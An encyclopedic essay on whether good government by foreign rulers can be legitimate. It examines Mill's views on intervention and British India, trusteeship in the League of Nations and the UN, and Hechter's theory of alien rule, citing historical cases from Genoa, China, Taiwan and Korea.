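# Good government by outsiders and the right of peoples to govern themselves

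## Alien rule, self-government and the test case of a benevolent ruler

Alien rule is the government of one people by persons or institutions that belong to another. The best-known examples are the colonial empires. Butt (2013), in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism*, distinguishes settler colonies such as French Algeria, territories that foreigners administered for profit without settling in large numbers, such as British India and Japanese Taiwan, and maritime enclaves such as Hong Kong. Alien rule is a broader idea than colonialism. It includes forcible annexations such as Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, denies was colonial.

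Most complaints against alien rule concern how the rulers used their power, such as by killing people, forcing them to work and taking their land. But rulers can change their conduct. Suppose foreigners governed a people well, keeping the peace, running honest courts, building schools and taking nothing for themselves. What could that people still complain about?

One answer is that a people governed well by outsiders would have no complaint. If the point of government is to protect people and serve their interests, the nationality of the governors should matter no more than the nationality of a surgeon. The rival answer is that a patient can refuse the surgeon, and that a people under alien rule has lost control over decisions that were its own to make, which good administration does not restore. Philosophers, colonial officials and anti-colonial politicians have argued for both answers,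 and the argument is hard to follow without defining a few terms.

### Peoples, self-government and self-determination

A people is a group that shares political institutions or a commitment to having them. Accounts differ on what else is required. A people need not be a state. Ypi (2013), in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, counts indigenous societies and tribal groups as political collectives, because a definition limited to states would exclude many of those whom colonizers subjugated. Most recent accounts also don't require a people to be a cultural nation. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, rejects the nationalist idea that political borders should follow cultural ones, arguing that a government that privileges one culture devalues its citizens from other cultures.

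Valentini (2015), in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, points out that "a people" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to a set of individuals or to a collective agent with a will of its own. Anyone who says that foreign rulers wrong a people should be able to say which of these has the complaint.

Self-government means that a people makes its own laws and public decisions, whether or not it does so democratically. A kingdom under its own king is self-governing in this sense, even if few of its subjects have a say. Self-determination is a people's claim to decide its own political status and future, and is also a principle of international law. A people can exercise self-determination in a way that gives up some of its self-government, for example by voting freely to merge with a larger neighbour.

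These distinctions help with a saying often repeated in this debate, that good government is no substitute for self-government. Popik's *Good government is no substitute for self-government* reproduces a social media post that credits it to Gandhi. An earlier and better-documented source is a speech that Henry Campbell-Bannerman, the leader of Britain's Liberal Party, gave at Stirling on 23 November 1905, shortly before he became prime minister. Spender's biography, *Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman*, quotes him as saying that "good government can never be a substitute for government by the people themselves".

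The difference in wording matters because a native despot could satisfy the popular version, since his people would not be ruled by foreigners. "Government by the people themselves" sounds like a demand for representation, and Campbell-Bannerman had just said that he wanted Irish affairs in the hands of "a representative Irish authority". He was speaking about Home Rule, which meant a parliament in Dublin within the United Kingdom, and he looked forward to Ireland as a contented part of the Empire. He also called good administration "a good thing in itself", and advised Irish nationalists to accept administrative improvements as long as they led towards the larger goal. He did not oppose empire in general. In June 1904, welcoming an agreement with France over Egypt, Morocco and other territories, he had told the House of Commons that the two nations ought to work together at "civilising and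 developing the world".

### Harm, wrong and outweighed wrong

Harming people means leaving them worse off, while wronging them means treating them in a way that gives them a justified complaint. The two usually go together, but a baker who sells better bread harms the baker across the street without wronging him. Renzo gives an example of being wronged without being harmed. He and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces the family to do what Renzo favoured. Although the result suits him, Renzo argues that the outsider has wronged him, because he had an interest in making that decision together with his wife.

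If this is right, a defender of alien rule who points to rising incomes and falling mortality has answered the objection that it harms people, but not the objection that it wrongs them. But if people have an interest in deciding things together, a ruler who decides for them damages that interest, and this could reasonably be called a harm too. It is clearer to use "harm" only for losses that a good foreign ruler could avoid causing, such as loss of life, safety or income, and to ask separately whether depriving people of self-government wrongs them.

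A pro tanto wrong counts against an act and leaves a complaint even where other reasons outweigh it. The idea has its roots in the British philosopher W. D. Ross's concept of "prima facie duty", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes as the most innovative part of his ethics. *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* gives the example of someone who shoots an innocent bystander in the leg to save a million lives. The shooter infringes the bystander's right, however strong the reason for shooting. By contrast, a person who shoots a would-be murderer in the leg because nothing else will stop the attack infringes no right.

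Defenders of foreign rule can argue for it in two ways, and it is not always obvious which they have in mind. Suppose a foreign administration moves in to stop a massacre. Its defender may concede that the local people have a complaint but hold that the lives saved outweigh it. In that case the administrators presumably owe the local people an early departure and a share in decisions until then. Or the defender may hold that the local people have no complaint, in which case the administrators owe them nothing beyond doing the job well.

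Critics of alien rule need not claim that self-government overrides every other concern. Stilz says a group has a very weighty claim to self-determination when its rulers violate its human rights, deny it representation and leave it persistently alienated from its institutions. A group that is alienated but otherwise treated justly and allowed to vote still has a pro tanto claim to redraw political boundaries. Stilz thinks this weaker claim can justify imposing at least moderate burdens on other people, but may not justify heavy ones.

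### Why imagine a benevolent colonizer?

Benevolent alien rule is alien rule that protects basic rights and serves the interests of the ruled. People can use it as a test case without believing that such rule ever existed, and the historical record suggests that it did not. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold of Belgium held as private property from 1884 to 1908, officials took the families of rubber gatherers hostage until the men delivered their quotas, and Stilz reports that up to half the inhabitants died. Stilz does not consider the Congo exceptional, since colonial authorities also used forced labour in the Dutch East Indies, French Equatorial Africa and Spanish America.

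Despite the brutality of colonial history, philosophers imagine a benevolent colonizer to test whether colonial rule would still be wrong without its atrocities. Experimenters use the same method when they remove the known causes of an effect to see whether any of it remains. Murder and torture are wrong wherever they happen, so a list of colonial atrocities cannot show whether the colonial relationship itself was wrong. Renzo therefore asks whether colonizers would have fully met the objection to their rule if they had refrained from these crimes. He thinks they clearly would not have, and compares colonialism to slavery, which stays wrong however benevolent the master. Ypi also wants to explain what makes "even benign colonialism" wrong, and worries that a critique based only on brutality would leave subtler forms of colonialism unchallenged.

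If atrocities were the only objection to colonialism, the right remedy would be better colonialism, and some reformers sought exactly that. Stilz recounts that from the late nineteenth century, groups such as the British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society campaigned against lynching and forced labour in the colonies without questioning colonial rule. In 1934, a French critic of forced labour explained that he wanted to purify colonization precisely because he accepted that it was generally just.

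Butt finds that accounts of colonialism regularly mention the subjugation of one people by another, the imposition of a foreign culture, and exploitation. In the test case, a benevolent ruler would give up exploitation and could leave the local culture alone. The subjugation would remain, since the ruled would still live under an authority rooted elsewhere.

In Valentini's version, Sweden takes over Canada peacefully but without asking. Canadians keep their civil liberties and social services, and everyone has an equal right to take part in the decisions of the new, larger state. Real colonizers took countries over without agreement and then denied the inhabitants a vote. The example keeps only the first of these wrongs, so anyone who still objects to the Swedes must be objecting to the takeover.

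Not everyone still objects. Valentini uses the example to explain Ypi's position but rejects that position, concluding that colonialism was wrong for countless reasons but has no distinctive procedural wrong of its own. Philosophers now frame the disagreement as whether colonialism is wrong per se, meaning wrong even without the killing and enslaving. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, places Ypi, Stilz and Renzo among those who say yes. Valentini, Weltman and Margaret Moore say no. Moore calls colonialism only "contingently unjust", meaning that it has always been wrong in practice, but one can describe an instance that would not be.

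Weltman also warns against confusing this question with the question of which wrong of colonialism is fundamental, roughly in the sense that its other serious wrongs derive from it. Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan asked that second question in 2025, and their answer was the nonautonomy assumption, the colonizers' assumption that the colonized were not capable of running their own lives. Weltman replies that this answer does not compete with the accounts of Ypi, Stilz and Renzo, who were looking for a wrong present even in benign cases, where the assumption would presumably be absent. The logical point is sound, but it is doubtful that the assumption would be absent in those cases, because a ruler who takes over a country for its own good, on the ground that its people cannot manage, seems to act on that very assumption.

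The test depends on reactions to an invented case, and Stilz admits that a committed opponent can deny that benevolent colonialism is wrong. It also makes it easy to discuss colonialism without listening to anyone who lived under it. Butt cautions that Western academics who write with little regard to the voices of the colonized risk misunderstanding the injustice and compounding it. The test also cannot settle how to respond to domestic tyranny. Ypi expressly leaves aside humanitarian intervention and cases where benign colonial rule might have freed a group from domestic oppression.

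### From trusteeship to a right of peoples

After the First World War, governments for a time treated something like benevolent alien rule as a legal duty. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations made the colonies and territories of the defeated empires into mandates, which "advanced nations" were to govern on the League's behalf. The idea was trusteeship. A trustee manages property for a beneficiary who cannot yet manage it, and the drafters applied this to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", whose well-being and development they called "a sacred trust of civilization".

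The League of Nations Covenant set three levels of outside control for mandated territories. Certain communities of the former Turkish Empire could be provisionally recognized as independent nations, subject to the advice and assistance of a mandatory power, and their wishes had to be a principal consideration in choosing that power. In Central Africa, the mandatory power would run the administration itself and had to guarantee freedom of conscience and prohibit abuses such as the slave trade. South West Africa and some Pacific islands would be governed under the mandatory power's own laws, as if they were part of its territory. Every mandatory power had to submit an annual report to be examined by a permanent commission, which Stilz notes was often staffed by former colonial administrators.

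In 1945 the founders of the United Nations kept the trust and added the principle of self-determination. Article 1(2) of the UN Charter lists among the organization's purposes friendly relations based on "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". In Article 73 the founders accepted a "sacred trust" for every territory whose people had not yet attained full self-government, not only for those of defeated powers. The inhabitants' interests were to be "paramount", and the administering states undertook to develop self-government according to each people's stage of advancement. Article 73 does not mention independence, but Article 76, on the separate trusteeship system, names self-government or independence as possible goals.

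All these provisions required competence before self-rule. The UN General Assembly (1960) reversed the order in Resolution 1514, the declaration on independence for colonial countries and peoples. It declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It also called for immediate steps to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations", which left little room for a colonial power to argue that its doubts about a people's readiness were sincere and therefore not a pretext. The resolution was more cautious about borders. It condemned any attempt to disrupt a country's territorial integrity, which offered little to minorities inside the new states.

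The two human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, share a first article, under which all peoples have the right of self-determination. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984) explains that this right comes before all the others because the Committee considers its realization essential to guaranteeing individual human rights. This is an instrumental argument, based on the results of self-government, and it does not quite apply to a benevolent ruler, who by definition already protects basic rights. So although the law firmly supports self-determination, it does not explain why a well-governed people would have a complaint.

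### Rule with and without governors

Foreigners can govern directly or indirectly. In direct rule, their own officials make and enforce the laws. Indirect rule was the colonial practice of governing through native authorities. In northern Nigeria, for example, British officials kept the emirs in office and worked through the emirs' courts and tax collectors. A farmer there might seldom have met a British official, but one ranked above the emir and could overrule him.

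Outsiders have informal control over a people when they hold power over its public choices without governing it, through trade, credit, standards or supply. The country has its own parliament and flag, and no foreign official ranks above the local ruler, but a lender or supplier may still leave its ministers very little to decide.

Whether this should be classed with colonial rule depends partly on definition. Butt notes that too narrow a definition of "colonialism" excludes communities that regard their own experience as colonial, while too broad a definition covers almost any dealings between unequal countries. The 1966 covenants at least leave the question open, because self-determination there has an economic side. Peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth, and the Human Rights Committee asked states to report whatever prevents them from doing so, whether or not a foreign government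 created the obstacle.

This raises the questions of what wrong, if any, a benevolent foreign ruler does, and whether outsiders could do the same wrong without ruling. If the wrong is giving orders to people who never agreed to take them, then a country whose foreign suppliers and creditors give no orders does not suffer it, though it may have other grievances. If the wrong is taking away a people's control of its own future, outsiders might do it without governing anyone.

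## Mill: freedom a people must win for itself, and the exception he made

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), the English philosopher and economist, thought foreigners should hardly ever free a people from its own tyrant. He also thought the British were right to rule India without asking the Indians. Both opinions came from his concern with whether a people was becoming capable of governing itself. It is less clear whether that concern gives a people grounds to object when outsiders govern it well.

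### Freeing a people from its own tyrant

Mill spent the first half of *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) attacking Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, for obstructing the Suez Canal, which Palmerston thought would damage English interests. He then turned to when one country may intervene in another's affairs. He doubted that anyone had yet considered this as a moral question. The question he found difficult was whether a free country may help a people fighting its own government for free institutions.

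Mill generally opposed foreign intervention to free a people from their government, provided the government is native and has no foreign backing. He assumed that such an intervention ought to benefit the people it is meant to free. Free institutions will benefit them only if the institutions last, and they last only where enough people are determined to defend them, because some new ruler, general or group of conspirators will always have something to gain by overturning them. The only test of this determination that Mill trusted was whether enough people to win the contest would "brave labour and danger for their liberation".

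A people that passes the test can defeat a purely native tyrant without help. If a people fails the test, foreigners who remove the tyrant cannot supply the determination it lacks, and Mill expected it to lose its freedom again within months or years. The next strongman might even leave the parliament in place and ignore it.

Mill also thought of the struggle as an education. People become attached to what they have sacrificed for, and those who have risked their lives for their country learn to put its interest above their own. They miss this education if a foreign army wins the war for them.

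Mill considered the objection that nobody learns the virtues of a free citizen while living as a slave, so a people must be free before it can become fit for freedom. He granted that this would be conclusive if intervention "would really give them freedom", but he didn't believe that it would.

Mill's weakest step is to infer that a people who fail to overthrow their rulers lack the will to be free. He expected a people who valued freedom to overcome any force their rulers could raise inside the country, even with the whole public revenue to spend. But a dictator with a loyal army and a competent secret police can hold down a population that detests him, and their failure to overthrow him is little evidence of how they would treat a free constitution.

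The prediction that freedom given by foreigners does not last has a mixed record. The Afghan republic, which foreign armies had supported for almost twenty years, collapsed in August 2021 as they left, much as Mill would have expected. West Germany and Japan, where the victors of 1945 supervised the writing of new constitutions, remained democracies. Mill could have approved of those two occupations, because he allowed a country that had won a defensive war to refuse peace with a ruler who would remain a menace to it. Their success is surprising given his theory, though he might have pointed out that both countries had had elected parliaments before. He also claimed only that intervention could "seldom" be right, and expressly declined to say never.

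### When the oppressor is foreign

Mill's answer changes when the people is fighting a foreign power, or a native government that survives only through foreign support. Even a people attached to freedom can lose to a much stronger nation, so its defeat is not evidence that it is unfit for freedom. Outsiders who help it are restoring a balance that another outsider has upset. Mill also argued that a rule of non-intervention has to bind every government, since otherwise despots will rescue one another while free countries look on. He therefore considered intervention to enforce non-intervention always rightful, though not always prudent.

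His example was the Hungarian revolt against Austria in 1848 and 1849. Mill thought it might not have been right for England to join the Hungarians while they were fighting only Austria. But when the Hungarians seemed likely to win and Russia sent an army to crush them, he thought England could honourably have announced that it would help Hungary if Russia helped Austria. It is not obvious why he hesitated over the earlier stage, since he admitted that Austrian rule was "in some sense a foreign yoke", and by his own argument a foreign yoke removed the reasons for staying out.

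Mill condemned the annexation of any civilized people except by its own "spontaneous election". Of his remarks, this one bears most directly on benevolent alien rule, but he did not argue for it. He wrote that discussing the immorality of such conquests would be an affront to the reader, and the only reason he offered was that honest people already agreed. He made no allowance for conquerors who governed well, so he would have condemned even the peaceful Swedish takeover of Canada in Valentini's example.

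### The exception for "barbarians"

This protection covered only what Mill called "members of an equal community of nations, like Christian Europe". He thought it a grave error to apply the same rules to relations between civilized nations and barbarians, and he used this distinction to defend the French in Algeria and the British in India against their critics.

He gave two reasons. The first was that international morality depends on reciprocity. Each side keeps the rules because it expects the other to, and Mill asserted that barbarians could not be relied on to keep any rules, because their minds were not capable of so great an effort. The second was that foreign rule was likely to do them good. He thought that independence helped an advanced people to develop but generally hindered a barbarous one, and he asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off if they had never belonged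 to the Roman Empire.

Mill concluded that barbarians have no rights as a nation except a right to the treatment that will soonest fit them to become one. But he thought the ordinary moral rules "between man and man" still bound their conquerors, so a colonial official who robbed or killed an Indian did wrong. Valentini distinguishes between a people as a set of individuals and a people as a collective agent. In those terms, Mill accepted that the individuals could have complaints but denied that they yet formed a collective agent that could have one.

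The reciprocity argument justifies little even if one accepts its insulting premise. If a neighbour never keeps agreements, that may be a reason to stop making them with him, but it gives nobody a right to run his household. Mill's main example also fits the argument badly. In 1856 the British annexed Oudh, a kingdom in northern India, and Mill defended the annexation partly on the ground that its princes had broken a treaty that required them to reform their administration. Holding them to that promise makes little sense if they belonged to a people that could not be expected to keep one.

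Mill also defended the annexation by arguing that Britain was responsible for the misgovernment of Oudh, a country it did not govern. The British had guaranteed Indian princes against both foreign attack and internal revolt. In Mill's account, an Asiatic despot had only ever feared conquest and rebellion, so once British troops had removed both dangers, the princes became either extortionate or helpless. He therefore thought that taking Oudh over was a duty Britain had put off for fifty years. He did not discuss withdrawing the troops to end this responsibility, although his own principle would suggest it. A few pages later, he wrote that a government which needs foreign support against its own citizens ought not to exist.

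The exception depends on the claim that foreign rule would benefit the people under it. Mill had made the same claim earlier in 1859, in the first chapter of *On Liberty*. He argued there that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, never merely for their own good, but he excluded children and what he called backward states of society from this rule. Despotism, he wrote, is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims to improve them and succeeds. Until people can improve through free and equal discussion, he thought, they can only obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne, if they are lucky enough to find one.

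Mill thus attached a demanding condition to the exception, because good intentions were not enough. The exception is also somewhat hard to reconcile with his view that outsiders cannot make a people free by removing its tyrant, since it assumes that they can prepare a people for freedom by ruling it. He presumably thought that years of training could do what a single military victory could not. But he had said that the virtues of freedom have their best chance of developing in a people's struggle against its own tyrant, and a people in training would have no such tyrant to struggle against.

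### What a good despot does to his subjects

Mill saw the danger of such training more clearly when he wrote about kings. In the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued against the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. For the sake of argument, he granted nearly everything claimed for such a ruler, including good laws, fair taxes, honest judges and the best men in every post, but he pointed out that the despot would have to be all-seeing to manage this.

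The result would be one man of superhuman energy running the affairs of a "mentally passive people". Few people think hard about matters they can't influence, so public questions would interest only some scholars and trainee bureaucrats. Mill thought moral capacities would shrink too, because people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it and turn to making money and amusing themselves. He considered a good despotism worse than a bad one in any country at all advanced in civilization, because the good one saps the energy people need to resist. He blamed the mild rule of Augustus for the Romans' failure to rebel against Tiberius.

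Mill thought that a considerate despot could remove much of the harm by allowing a free press, local self-management and elected councils while keeping the final power himself, but that this arrangement would not last. Sooner or later public opinion would turn against him on something important. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king, and if he refused, he would have to suppress the opposition or face a permanent conflict that he would eventually lose. Meanwhile his subjects would know that they held their liberties "on sufferance", since he could take them back at any moment.

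Mill connected this to his argument about intervention. If a ruler improved a people's affairs without improving the people, he wrote, the good government would last no longer than freedom usually does when foreign armies liberate a people without their co-operation. The best excuse for despotism he could think of was that a despot could educate his subjects, but he thought educated people would eventually demand control of their own affairs.

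Despite these arguments, Mill defended British rule in India by distinguishing stages of civilization. In some societies, he wrote in the chapter on dependencies, a vigorous despotism teaches people something they need to learn before they can advance. In others, people have already learned obedience too well, and because nothing in the society produces improvement by itself, a good despot is almost their only hope. Mill argued that good native despots are rare and soon die, but that a civilized ruling country ought to be able to supply one after another.

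### Governing India from London

Mill said that a foreign power ought to be able to supply good despots, but he spent most of the chapter explaining why it usually wouldn't. He set aside the British possessions in America and Australia, whose settlers he considered fit for representative government and who already had it for their internal affairs. His concern was India, where the solution that seemed obvious to others was to appoint a minister who would answer to Parliament. Mill thought this about the worst arrangement possible. He argued that a government is free only if it answers to the people it governs, so a minister answering to Parliament would leave India under a despotism, with a foreign electorate as the despot.

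That electorate knew almost nothing about India. The causes of Indian prosperity or misery were too distant for English voters to notice, so officials got no credit for governing well and could govern very badly without attracting attention. Mill thought that when voters did take an interest, they nearly always interfered in the wrong place. His example was the popular demand that government schools in India offer Bible lessons to any pupil who wanted them. The English saw this as scrupulously fair, but Mill argued that Hindu parents would never believe that a government paid teachers to offer Christianity without meaning to convert their children.

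The English settlers in India were a worse problem. Mill thought that people who go to a conquered country to make their fortunes most need restraint, because they have the feelings that come with absolute power and none of the responsibility. The settlers regarded any protection of the Indians against them as an injury. They also had friends in England, a common language with the voters and access to the press, so ministers found it easier to give in to them than to defend the Indians. Even English sympathy for Indians tended to go to deposed princes and great landholders, who could find advocates in Parliament, rather than to the "silent myriads" they had oppressed.

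Replacing ignorant voters with conscientious officials would solve only part of the problem. Foreign officials do not feel what the people feel, and must learn slowly what any capable native knows almost by instinct. They rely on native informants but do not know whom to trust, and tend to trust the most servile. The people find it hard to believe that these strangers mean them well. Even a benevolent ruler would face these difficulties, because they can arise without bad intentions.

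Mill proposed to put a permanent body of experts between Parliament and India. Its members would have trained for the work from youth, spent years in the country and risen by merit. The cabinet would have only a right of inspection and a veto. Such a body would have "no duty to perform except to the governed", would stay in office when the government in London changed, and could defend Indian interests against English pressure. Mill thought good government was impossible under the circumstances, and he considered this the least bad of the available despotisms.

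He was describing the East India Company, the trading corporation that had conquered much of India and governed it under British government supervision. He had joined its London office in 1823, at seventeen, and stayed for thirty-five years. For about twenty of them he drafted the correspondence on relations with the Indian princely states, so when he defended the annexation of Oudh he was defending the work of his own office. He never visited India. In 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the Crown over Mill's written objections. At the end of the chapter *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, he wrote that it had been the Company's destiny to suggest the true theory of governing a semi-barbarous dependency, and then to perish.

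Mill's career gave him knowledge that most of his readers lacked, and a reason to think well of his employer. The proposal conflicts with a principle he states in the same chapter, that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government. The Company's officials were not responsible to Indians. Mill relied instead on their training and professional pride, and on rules that left the Company little to gain from misgovernment. But if the officials mistook what Indians needed, Indians could not remove them.

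### Keeping the argument and dropping the exception

Scholars disagree about how much of Mill's thinking depends on the exception. Beaumont and Li (2022), in *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire*, separate empire, a form of political order, from imperialism, a process of aggressive expansion. They argue that Mill's liberalism permits a civilized state to rule a less civilized people to prepare it for democratic self-rule, but not to go to war to establish such rule. Mill wrote in the essay of 1859 that an aggressive war for an idea is as criminal as one for territory, and in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* that he was not aware of any community's having "a right to force another to be civilised". But he also said that barbarous nations were likely to benefit from being conquered, and it is hard to read that as a remark only about empires that already existed. Beaumont and Li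 could probably best reply that Mill described such conquests as beginning in self-defence, when a civilized government had lost patience with dangerous neighbours.

Tunick's *Tolerant Imperialism* answers a different charge, that Mill wanted to force Indians to become like Englishmen. Tunick argues that Mill opposed forced assimilation and defended British interference as a way to protect legal rights, toleration and a commercial society. Mill's hostility to Bible lessons in government schools fits this reading well. But Tunick's argument concerns how the British should use their power, and does not settle what entitled them to it.

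The international relations scholar Beate Jahn reads imperialism as central to Mill's theory. If she is right, removing the passages on barbarians would change the theory. Her reading has some support, because Mill used the same idea, a people's fitness for free institutions, both to argue that foreigners should stay out of Europe's revolutions and to justify British rule in India.

Yet the essay became famous in the twentieth century largely through Michael Walzer, an American political theorist who left out its rule that barbarians have no national rights. Walzer (2007), in *Mill's "A Few Words on Non-Intervention"*, recalls that the essay was a favourite text of the movement against the Vietnam War. American leaders kept saying that Vietnamese freedom depended on the Vietnamese themselves, and the war's opponents took them at their word. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer kept Mill's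 view that a people has to win its own freedom, along with the permission to counter another power's intervention, and added a permission to stop massacres and enslavement. Beaumont, in *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence*, calls this use of the essay "highly selective", because Walzer also set aside the half about British foreign policy.

Dropping Mill's exception changes the argument itself as well as how widely it applies. Mill valued the struggle for freedom because it tended to produce freedom that lasted. Walzer treats self-determination as a people's right to become free by its own efforts if it can, so outsiders should normally respect the attempt even when it is going to fail. On that view, foreigners who step in uninvited could wrong a people even while improving its prospects. A critic of benevolent alien rule needs this kind of claim, but Mill's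 premises about fitness and lasting results don't establish it.

### Unimproved or wronged?

Mill conceded this when he said that the case for freeing a people from outside would be conclusive if it worked. He objected to intervention because he thought it did not work. If a foreign ruler found a method that did, Mill's objection would no longer apply, and the people would have no complaint on those grounds.

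The good despot argument is more serious, because the loss it describes falls even on people with excellent courts and roads. But if people have a real interest in using their own judgement on public questions, as Mill believed, then a foreign ruler who keeps them passive neglects their interests and so is not benevolent. The objection does not apply to a ruler who develops their abilities through schools, local councils and a free press, at least until they ask to govern themselves. Mill expected that demand to come, and he gave good reasons for thinking that a benevolent despotism would either give way to it or turn harsh. Those are reasons to expect such rule to end, but they do not show that the rulers wronged anyone before then.

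It matters, then, who decides when a people is ready. The only test Mill trusted was a people's willingness to face danger for its own liberation, and a colonized people that takes up arms against its rulers has met it. Defeat does not show that it was unfit, since Mill himself said that even a people wholly fit for freedom may lose to a stronger foreign power. Mill could answer that fighting foreigners is easier than running a parliament, but he would then need a different test, and the foreign ruler applying it would have an interest in the result.

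In a few places Mill did appeal to more than results. He wrote that if the settler colonies, after a full trial of union, deliberately wished to leave, Britain ought to let them go "on every principle of morality and justice", and he did not make this depend on whether independence would be good for them. He also wanted every office in the empire open to colonists, because he thought that excluding even one of them for a trait they all shared insulted them all. He made no such demand for Indians, and wanted the viceroy of India chosen "from all Englishmen".

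Mill wrote that subjects who owe their freedoms to a ruler's permission are "legally slaves", even if their master is indulgent. He was thinking of a king ruling his own people, but the description fits a people under a benevolent foreign power just as well, and it would remain true however much their rulers taught them.

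## The case that fair and effective alien rule can be legitimate

Mill justified foreign rule by ranking peoples, so anyone who rejects the ranking can reject the justification too. A later defence is based instead on the scarcity of competent government. People who lack it can lose their savings, their health and sometimes their lives. Companies in trouble hire managers from outside, and states occasionally do the same. Mark Carney, a Canadian, ran the Bank of England from 2013 to 2020. If the public will accept a foreigner running its central bank, it might also accept one with broader powers of government.

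The American sociologist Michael Hechter developed this idea into a theory. In *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* (2009), he disputed the common belief that people would rather have bad rulers of their own kind than good foreign ones. If that were true, people would judge their rulers by identity rather than competence, and everyone would be liable to get worse government than they could have. Hechter admitted there was plenty of evidence of hostility to foreign rulers but thought others had exaggerated how widespread it was.

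### Hechter's two conditions

Hechter (2013) argues in *Alien Rule* that alien rule becomes legitimate to the degree that it is both effective and fair. Effective rulers give people access to a growing economy and a good supply of collective goods, such as roads, courts and schools, that suit the local culture. The Bible lessons that Mill opposed in Indian government schools would fail this test, however well they were taught. Fair rulers follow procedural justice, which roughly means applying the same rules to everyone and deciding cases impartially. Neither condition requires the ruled to have chosen their rulers. Hechter distinguishes elected from imposed alien rulers, and thinks that even imposed ones can gain legitimacy if they have incentives to govern well.

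His definition of alien rule is very broad. In the book's second chapter, also called *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, he says that it exists whenever people of one cultural group govern, in the sense of administer, a culturally distinct group. This covers colonies, military occupations and multinational states in which some nations regard the rulers as alien. It also covers companies after a takeover, university departments under an outside head, and stepfamilies. If the same two conditions explain why employees accept new owners and why colonies accept governors, the theory is supported by more than a few episodes of imperial history. But a colonized people cannot escape its rulers by resigning, as an employee can, or by growing up, as a stepchild does.

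The definition also depends on culture rather than political membership. George I, the German prince who became king of Great Britain in 1714, would count as an alien ruler, although he owed his throne to an act of the English Parliament.

### A magistrate for hire

The medieval republic of Genoa is the most favourable of Hechter's political cases. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, dominated the city in the twelfth century and fought each other in a series of civil wars from 1164. The economic historian Avner Greif explains in *Building a State* how an outsider helped to end them. In 1194 the emperor Henry VI demanded ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute under the existing constitution, and the emperor's agent proposed a podestà, a magistrate from outside Genoa who would govern the city, judge its disputes and command its forces. The first podestà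 died during the Sicilian campaign. The Genoese chose his successor without consulting the emperor and, although he threatened to treat them as rebels, continued to choose the podestà themselves.

Being foreign qualified the podestà for the job, since a local would probably have had ties to one of the clans. To keep him neutral, the city barred him and his relatives from marrying, buying property, trading or socializing in Genoa. He brought his own soldiers, and Greif's explanation of the peace depends on their number. The podestà had too few to seize the city. He also had little reason to help one clan defeat the other, because the winner would be strong enough to refuse to pay him. But he had enough soldiers to tip the balance if he fought alongside a clan under attack, so neither clan could expect to gain by attacking.

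Under this system, Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, about twice the earlier rate, and its population more than tripled during the thirteenth century. The peace did not last, because the clans had never stopped arming. The system broke down after 1339, and Genoa had thirty-nine revolts and civil wars in the next two hundred years.

The podestà was an alien ruler by Hechter's definition, but he was also an employee. A council of Genoese chose him, usually for one year, and a larger assembly had to approve major policies. After his term, he had to stay in the city for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breach of the rules. His incentives were good because the Genoese had designed them. His case supports the claim that people will accept foreign rulers who govern well, but it does little to defend colonial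 rule, since colonized peoples could not audit their governors or decline to reappoint them.

### The Chinese customs service

The foreign-run customs service in China was partly hired and partly imposed. In 1854, after rebels had taken the walled city of Shanghai, Chinese officials and foreign consuls agreed that foreign inspectors would supervise the collection of duties there. The arrangement spread to other ports, and from 1863 to 1911 an Ulsterman, Robert Hart, headed the service as an official of the Qing dynasty. Hart reminded his foreign staff that they worked for China. They collected duties more reliably than the old system had, built lighthouses and set up a national post office. The court valued the revenue and kept Hart on. *Far from Heimat*, a study of the German colony at Kiaochow Bay, notes that the service survived until 1949, long after the dynasty had fallen.

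China's choice was less free than this suggests. Chinese governments had an honest tax collector, but for decades treaties that foreign powers had won by force kept them from setting the tariff, which was held at about 5 per cent. After the revolution of 1911, foreign banks took custody of the revenue so that China's foreign creditors would be paid first. When Sun Yat-sen's government in Canton demanded a share in 1923, the powers sent warships.

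### Taiwan, Korea and Iraq

Japan acquired Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910, so we can compare two colonies under the same foreign ruler. Korean resistance was stronger. In March 1919, crowds across Korea demonstrated for independence, and the Japanese suppressed them with great violence. Taiwan had no nationalist movement on that scale, although Japan had fought for years to subdue the island.

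*Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009), which Hechter wrote with two colleagues, offers two explanations for resistance. Native elites are more likely to join a nationalist movement if foreign rulers strip them of their authority and give them little reason to collaborate. The wider population is less likely to want self-determination if foreign rule is fair and effective. The comparison of Taiwan and Korea supported both explanations, since resistance was weaker where elites had better opportunities and where government was fairer. Resistance was also strongest in the earliest phases of occupation.

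But the two colonies also differed in that Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had no comparable state to lose. The Scholar's Stage's *Understanding Taiwanese Nationalism* notes that Taiwan had been controlled since 1683 by the Qing dynasty, who were themselves Manchus ruling a multiethnic empire. In 1895 the Taiwanese passed from one distant dynasty to another, which may explain much of the difference.

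Weak resistance is also poor evidence that people were content. Between 1921 and 1934, prominent Taiwanese petitioned the Japanese parliament fifteen times for a legislature of their own, without success. Many of the petitioners had received a Japanese education and done fairly well under Japanese rule, and although they did not rebel, they were clearly dissatisfied with how they were governed.

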